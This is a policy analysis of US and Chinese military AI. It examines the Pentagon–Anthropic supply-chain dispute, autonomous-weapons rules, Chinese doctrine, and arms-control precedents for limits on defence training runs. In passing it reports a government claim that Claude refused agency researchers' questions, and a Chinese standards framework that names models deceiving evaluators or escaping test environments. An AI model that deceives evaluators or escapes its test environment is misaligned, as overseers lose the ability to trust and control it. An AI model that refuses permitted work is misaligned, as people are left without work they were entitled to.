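Hegseth's contract clause conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Claude was already running on classified systems. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays an Al Jazeera report, the armed forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

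Anthropic's contract barred the use of its products for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for "all lawful purposes". In February Hegseth asked the company to drop both limits, and it refused. On 3 March he determined under two laws that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, which allowed the department to keep the company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

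Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on the first, which she considered "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority thought the law behind this designation does not require the supplier to have bad intentions, but the dissenting judge disagreed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

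The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

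After the Washington ruling, the Pentagon confirmed that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had decided, Morse considered a rehearing likely (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

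The dispute was about how a model could be used and whether a company may set conditions for a government, so it is only indirect evidence about limits on training. The Pentagon did not claim to be above the law, and a treaty the United States had ratified would be law. But it gave up a model it was using in classified work rather than accept two restrictions, one of which concerned weapons it said it was not using. It would probably resist even more strongly if a limit gave a foreign government some influence over its models.

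The ruling also gives the Pentagon a reason to want its own models, because if a supplier is a risk because it trained the model, every outside developer is a risk to some degree. Trump's memorandum addresses this through contracts. Agencies must use several suppliers and ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change a system that forces depend on.

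### Autonomous weapons: a pending rule and a new command

Trump's memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. No new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

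CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the new version of the directive treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, since the current directive concentrates on the weapon that the software directs. It might also bring some large models under review for the first time. That review might still come only after the models are trained, because the 2023 version does not cover science and technology work, according to remarks Horowitz made to reporters at the time, reported by Breaking Defense.

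In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document, which describes a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

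Both can be accurate, because the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But unless monitoring counts as involvement, the doctrine is hard to reconcile with Treasury Secretary Bessent's statement in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions.

On 30 September, less than a week after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Led by a four-star officer, it will develop and supply drones and robots for all the services. The Pentagon has 11 such commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up a component of the new command.

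The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to propose a commander to the president and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach initial capability. Congress has to authorise a command of this kind. If it does not act, the defense secretary is expected to delegate whatever powers he already has, according to the memo.

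The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. A cap on training computation would barely affect the software on a small drone, but it would have more effect on the models used to plan a swarm's mission or help engineers write its code.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed bills on human responsibility for military AI. Bills of this kind specify who must make a decision and who answers for it, so they would not limit the size of the model. Their legal form still matters because a president can cancel a memorandum with one sentence, as Trump did that month, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz's fellow commentator and the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons into law for a similar reason.

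### What China's armed forces want from AI

Chinese strategists divide the modernisation of their armed forces into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplied tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatisation" connects them, so that a radar in one place can guide a missile fired from another. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI interprets the data from this network, recommends or makes decisions, and directs uncrewed weapons.

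Chinese writers expect intelligentised warfare between armies that have reached the third stage. They believe the side that understands the battlefield and decides faster will have the advantage, and some write about attacking the enemy's data and algorithms as well as its forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2020 the Communist Party called for the armed forces to pursue all three stages together, and set a goal for 2027, the army's centenary.

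This doctrine creates demand for at least two kinds of AI. Drones and missiles need compact software that works without a radio link. Headquarters need large models that can read reports, simulate an enemy and draft plans. A training limit would mainly affect the large models, which Chinese strategists expect to speed up decisions.

AI is central to China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, which calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", according to War on the Rocks. The Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, called for using AI across the economy, more computing power and data, and faster work on uncrewed and intelligent combat forces and on ways to counter them. They also called for better AI governance, but not for a limit on the size of models.

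State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". He argued that it had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service, which would want an exemption from any training limit that covered defence programmes. He does not command troops, so his article is not military doctrine. But he published it shortly before Xi went to Washington to discuss AI risks, which suggests that Beijing saw no contradiction between discussing the risks and pursuing the military advantages.

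### How little is public about China's rules

China has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. It has described its policy in papers for foreign readers, most recently the 2025 white paper. These call for human control but do not specify which tests engineers must run or whose approval they need.

China's 2023 civilian measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a laboratory that trains a model only for the armed forces. China's data security law leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission would presumably also issue any rules on military AI, but it publishes few of its regulations.

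Outsiders have to rely on articles by Chinese officers, procurement notices, patents and weapons shown at exhibitions. These sources are better evidence of what the armed forces want than of what they forbid. Officers may write about concepts that their superiors never adopt, and a tender does not prove that a system works. China's internal rules may be stricter than the Pentagon's, or there may be hardly any.

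### Where the models come from

The Pentagon buys its most advanced general-purpose models. In June and July 2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though actual spending may be much lower. Under Trump's memorandum, agencies should by default adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may develop their own when security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Nguyen describes the government as a large customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

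China's armed forces also draw on civilian models. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the armed forces' Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had made public. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this in China.

Chinese models have since become more important. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from military bodies that year mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Georgetown University researchers examined nearly 2,900 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and universities among the suppliers, alongside the traditional state-owned arms makers. The notices cover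 all kinds of AI, so they do not show how much China spends on large models, and no public total is comparable with the American ceilings.

Adapting a model takes far less computation than creating one. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The Llama version behind ChatBIT had 13 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens:

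6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

The Chinese researchers reportedly used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each contained 500 tokens, which is an assumption, they had 50 million tokens:

6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

On these figures, the adaptation took about 1/40,000 as much computation as the original training. Even the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow it, because the treaty's cap on further training of existing models, 10²³ operations, is thousands of times what the adaptation used.

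A limit on civilian AI training would therefore constrain both armed forces, even if it never mentioned them, because they could not buy a more powerful model from a company that was not allowed to train one. They could still keep and adapt the models they already had, including publicly released ones that nobody can withdraw. The limit would restrict military AI more than any text on the subject that the two governments have endorsed.

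### What an exempt programme would need

If governments exempted defence from such a limit, a ministry that wanted a larger model would have to train it itself or pay someone else to do so. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips about 290 days at 40% utilisation, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $140 million, less than the ceiling of one of the Pentagon's four agreements. Ten times as much computation would cost about $1.4 billion. Experiments, data and engineers could multiply either figure, but the United States could still afford the total.

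Money is therefore a smaller obstacle for the Pentagon than people and equipment. The companies employ most of the engineers who know how to train such models and own most of the suitable data centres. To finish the smaller run in 90 days, a ministry would need about 32,000 chips instead of 10,000, housed in a building secure enough for classified work.

Trump's memorandum gave officials 90 days to produce a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A facility with enough chips to serve a large model to many users could also train one, though the agencies might only run purchased models there. An exemption would therefore become more useful as the agencies built more of their own computing facilities.

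American restrictions on advanced chips would make it harder for China to equip an exempt programme. Its armed forces could take priority over companies for the chips available, with some harm to the civilian economy. But the Chinese state has more power than the American government to direct companies and their engineers to military work, so the distinction between a company's data centre and a defence programme may matter less in China.

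### No published limit on the size of defence models

Neither the United States nor China appears to have a published rule limiting the size or capability of models trained for defence. The American documents regulate purposes, approvals, testing and records. Since September 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to record which models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such records do not restrict the models themselves, though they might one day help an inspector.

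The US government has used training computation as a threshold before. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations but did not limit the size of the models they could train. The order also called for the memorandum that became NSM-25 (AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*). Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

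The absence of a published limit is stronger evidence that no limit exists in the United States than in China. The Pentagon publishes detailed policies on military AI, which would probably mention a limit on its own models. China publishes so little that almost nothing can be inferred from the absence. The classified annex to Trump's memorandum could contain a limit, but that is unlikely, because in the public text he orders agencies to obtain the most advanced models "without delay".

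## What the record suggests about training limits on defence programmes

Suppose an American or Chinese defence ministry trains an AI model with 10²⁶ operations in its own classified data centre to analyse intelligence and draft plans. No company sells the model, and the ministry discloses nothing about it. The table covers the international texts on AI that either government has accepted since 2019. It shows whether each text applies to AI development, whether it is binding, whether outsiders can check compliance, and whether it covers classified work.

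| Text | Accepted by | Reaches development? | Binds? | Outside checks? | Covers classified work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Both | Yes: legal review, risk assessment | No | No | Unspecified |
| Paper with Britain and France on nuclear decisions, 2022 | United States | No | No | No | In effect, for nuclear decisions |
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Both | Only in general terms | No | No | Unspecified |
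| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | Yes: oversight, documentation, testing | No | No, only the state's own staff audit | In principle |
| Resolutions 78/241 (2023) and 79/62 (2024) on autonomous weapons | United States | No ceiling or procedure | No | No | Unspecified |
| Resolutions 78/265 and 78/311, 2024 | Both | For civilian AI only | No | No | No, they exclude military AI |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | United States | Yes: "appropriate human involvement" | No | No | Unspecified |
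| Lima understanding, 2024 | Both | Only a "prudent and responsible" attitude | No | No | In effect, for nuclear decisions |
| Resolution 79/239 on military AI, 2024 | Almost certainly both | Yes: existing law at every stage | No | No | Unspecified |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, 2025 | Almost certainly China | No new rule, but a meeting | No | No | Unspecified |
| Washington dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both | No | No | No, each government reports on itself | Unspecified |
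| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States; unconfirmed by China | No | No | No | Unspecified |
| CCW definition and mandate, 2026 | Neither blocked them | Undecided | Not yet | No | Unspecified |

None of these texts would restrict the model. The ministry could train a model of any size even under the Political Declaration, the most demanding of them.

China's vote on resolution 80/23 is unconfirmed, but a yes would not change the result, because that text concerns human control of nuclear command systems. The Lima sentence on military AI comes closer to a training limit, but it calls only for prudence. *中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese state television report from October, repeated that sentence along with the nuclear pledge, so China evidently still stands by it. The Shenzhen understanding is even vaguer, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*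 (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

Only the two civilian resolutions clearly exclude the armed forces. If a draft contained a numerical ceiling, though, both delegations would probably try to exempt classified work first.

### The case for expecting a refusal

Both governments accept rules on who takes decisions and how armed forces use AI. They avoid rules on development, keep military matters out of their texts on civilian AI, and resist binding agreements. A training limit on defence programmes would depart from all three practices, so a pessimist would expect both to refuse it.

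Both governments have accepted that developers should take care, and China already regulates some training at home, so the claim about development is too broad. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, explains that companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules on handling and labelling training data, and that regulators may inspect the data and the algorithms. A newer framework from a Chinese standards committee mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends, but does not require, that developers validate safety during training.

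Beijing therefore does not object in principle to officials examining how a developer trains a model, but these are Chinese officials examining companies that serve the Chinese public. An army would give up much more by letting foreign inspectors do the same. Neither government has accepted a ceiling on the AI it may build or let a rival see how it builds its systems.

Civilian AI texts exclude armed forces largely because UN committees divide the work between them, so the exclusion adds little to the case for pessimism about limits on military AI. Although both governments resist binding rules on AI, they are parties to treaties that ban the development of biological and chemical weapons.

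The motives of the United States and China are better evidence of how they would respond to training limits than their votes on AI resolutions. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth treated slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, and Chinese strategists expect the side that decides faster to have the advantage. A government that holds either view would see a training limit as giving up a military capability before anyone knows what it is worth. To accept a limit, it would also have to trust a rival whose classified work it cannot see.

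### How far past votes predict the answer

Neither government is known to have received a formal proposal for a training limit on its defence programmes, so neither has refused one. The lack of a proposal is still some evidence of their positions, because either could have put the subject on the agenda. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published by the Center for American Progress in September 2026, urged them to discuss the pace of AI development in their dialogue. It suggested they start by finding a way to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research. Neither government mentioned pacing in its published results.

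Votes in non-binding forums are also weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance (odds of 7 to 3) that a government would refuse any training limit on its defence programmes. Governments that would refuse and governments that would accept are about equally likely to endorse a pledge like the one made in Lima, so an endorsement leaves the odds roughly unchanged. Staying away from a UN meeting on military AI is stronger evidence. If a government that would refuse is twice as likely to stay away as one that would accept, the odds become 14 to 3, or about 82%. But if the government skips UN meetings on most subjects, its absence is weak evidence of its position on AI, and the estimate stays near 70%.

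American hostility to the UN partly fits the last case. When the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, AP reported. She said it would support work among "like-minded nations". A bilateral limit would avoid the UN, but her objection would still apply, because the United States would have to run the limit jointly with China, surely one of the governments she had in mind.

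Both governments have also reversed their positions within two years, the United States on the autonomous weapons resolutions and China on the REAIM summit documents. A forecast based on today's positions may no longer hold after the next American election.

However, these reversals concerned commitments that required little sacrifice. They also make a training limit less attractive, because a government that expects its partner to change course within two years has less reason to give up a capability now. On balance, the record is good evidence against a UN-run limit and against an unverified one. It is much weaker evidence about a reciprocal, verified limit between the United States and China, because it contains nothing similar.

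### What the two governments say about slowing AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Two days later Trump described calls for his government to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

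Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the same day that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Guo did not say whether developers should slow training. Amodei had combined a slowdown with export controls, so it is hard to tell how Beijing would have responded to a slowdown alone.

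Trump returned to the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, hours before his talks with Xi. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" that leaders had to manage very carefully, a point Yonhap included in its headline, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

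These statements are compatible if Trump rejects rules that international bodies make or that slow the technology, but accepts modest rules that he negotiates himself. It would be hard to design a training limit that meets his condition about value. A limit low enough to stop American companies from building larger models would cost their investors a great deal. A limit on defence programmes alone would cost investors little, but ministries could avoid it by buying commercial models.

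Bessent's position leaves even less room for a limit. He said on 20 November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead. On this view, a pause would weaken that defence unless China paused too and Washington could confirm it. The Straits Times also quoted him as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. If he expects the American lead in chips to last, he has little reason to accept the same ceiling for both countries.

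Chinese leaders talk more openly about losing control of AI. At a forum in 2026, Xi warned that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and called for measures to prevent loss of control, including laws, technological monitoring and early warning. The quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt and chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate. A training limit could fit among the measures Xi listed, but his list does not include one.

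In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), cites the analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. The post adds that the article does not call for slowing down and that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view.

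Some Chinese researchers go further than their government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview headlined "better slow than sorry". The newspaper noted that the views were not necessarily its own. Li Yan works at a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, whose minister wrote in September about AI's military importance. Li argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that healthy competition requires limits on military applications and a multilateral framework to cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines. The military limits concern applications, and although the cap could include a training limit, Li does not propose one.

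### Treaties that limited weapons development

The nuclear test bans are close precedents for training limits because testing, like training, is a step in developing a weapon. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and all three went on using those tests to develop warheads.

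In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Like a training limit, this was a numerical ceiling on a development activity. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the local rock, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the ceiling. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The treaty entered into force in 1990, with stronger verification.

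Two hostile governments were able to admit each other's technicians to some of their most secret sites because the instruments measured the size of an explosion and revealed little about the warhead's design. A training limit would need a similar method, perhaps one that counts a data centre's computing operations without revealing the model or its data.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States and China both signed it the day it opened for signature. They could accept it relatively easily because the United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and was investing in computer simulation, while China had finished its last series two months earlier. The treaty also provides for more than 300 stations to monitor the ground, oceans and air for signs of explosions, including radioactive material in the air.

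Neither the United States nor China has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states, including both powers, ratify it. Neither government has announced a nuclear explosion since signing, though American officials have questioned whether China strictly avoids even very small ones.

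An unratified treaty depends heavily on the leaders of the day. After Trump called for renewed nuclear testing in late October 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry said China would help uphold the treaty and hoped the United States would keep its promise to suspend tests, according to Infostart's *Máris vége a nagy amerikai–kínai „összeborulásnak”?* (2025).

The broader Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The United States had renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them and feared that poorer countries could make them cheaply. Governments agreed on the text quickly because it required no inspections.

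The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then violated it on a large scale. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme to Western governments, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

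In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and endanger its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. A limit on AI training would face the same objections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better argument against pessimism. It binds both powers, bans development and sends international inspectors to declared military and industrial sites. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, though none has ever done so. However, American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the same exception would presumably cover most large classified data centres.

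Naval limits are the oldest close parallel to limits on AI training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the aims of AI agreements and withdrawal from them, cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The parties limited new battleships to 35,000 tons. Tonnage was easy to define, as computation is for AI. Japan gave notice in 1934, was free of the limit after 1936 and then built two battleships nearly twice that size, each of which took about four years. By contrast, a country with 100,000 suitable chips could leave a training agreement and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

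### Where AI training differs

| | Nuclear test | Biological weapons work | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can detect | Shock waves, often from thousands of kilometres away | Very little, because the laboratory may resemble a vaccine plant | A data centre and its power use, but not what the chips compute |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Medicines and vaccines use similar equipment | The same model can serve civilian customers |
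| Expected military value | High, but the main powers had tested a great deal | Low or uncertain for a nuclear power | High, according to both governments |

Training, like biological work, is easier for a state to hide than a nuclear test. If each of the 10,000 chips in the hypothetical programme draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre needs 14 megawatts. Satellite images could reveal a building of that size, but not whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for thousands of analysts. Chips are still easier to track than microbes, since few companies can make the best ones and a large training run needs thousands of them.

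Governments would give up more under a training limit because AI also has civilian uses. They lost no significant industry when they stopped testing nuclear weapons, whereas an effective training limit would also apply to some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China.

A training limit also affects the balance of power differently from a test ban, which favours the states that have already tested most because they keep their data and the others can't catch up. Under a training limit, the leading country has to stop at the ceiling while its rival can keep advancing towards it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports the view of Chris McGuire, the former US official, that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington would therefore have to give up a lead it values. Beijing has more to gain from a ceiling, unless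 it expects to overtake the United States without one.

### Proposals that would cover military programmes

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by four researchers at MIRI, would prohibit the hypothetical model because it bans training above 10²⁴ operations, and the ministry used a hundred times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The paper describes a halt for all countries, and its account of the main terms includes no exception for armed forces. It lists secret state-backed projects inside member countries and countries that do not join as the two main threats to the agreement.

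The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. They would first have to find the chips, using sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody could then keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% utilisation, would take about five years to reach even the lower figure of 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds), and about 500 years to reach the total for the hypothetical model.

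Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. For a defence ministry, this could be a bigger sacrifice than the limit itself. Foreign inspectors would have to enter even a classified data centre that only runs purchased models and trains none, because it would contain more than 16 chips. The MIRI researchers accept that verification might leak sensitive information. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in later chips will reduce the need for visits, but inspectors would need the most access in the first years of an agreement, when the two governments would trust each other least.

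Voluntary declarations would be less intrusive, but the draft treaty's commentary rejects them because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The paper adds that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear once governments recognise what is at stake. If that is right, defence programmes would be easier to include before the two armed forces build large computing centres of their own.

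Better algorithms create another problem because they reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate the paper cites. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match today's 10²⁶ model after a little over four years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. Inspectors would interview researchers and look for unapproved methods in permitted training runs. A military laboratory seems very unlikely to allow this, because the interviews could reveal what it was working on.

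Insiders might expose a secret programme that inspectors missed, as the Soviet defector did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a May 1973 memorandum in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities that might exceed the agency's legal powers. Hundreds of pages of reports followed, but Schlesinger had asked employees to report to the agency itself. Under a training limit, whistleblowers would have to inform a foreign government or an international body, which the United States and China would both currently treat as espionage.

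Amodei's proposal would be easier for a defence ministry to adopt. He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with continuing access to training. He also wants checkpoints that apply when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. A government could give such an evaluator a security clearance and extend the arrangement to classified work. The evaluator might persuade American officials to stop a dangerous training run, but could not prove to Beijing that the run had stopped.

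The MIRI researchers write that their proposed agreement might have to last for decades, and concede that it lacks political support. They would begin with confidence-building and transparency, hoping that fear of superintelligence will persuade leaders to accept further measures. They also expect costs for industry and financial markets, so Trump's condition about value would be an obstacle even before negotiators discussed classified data centres.
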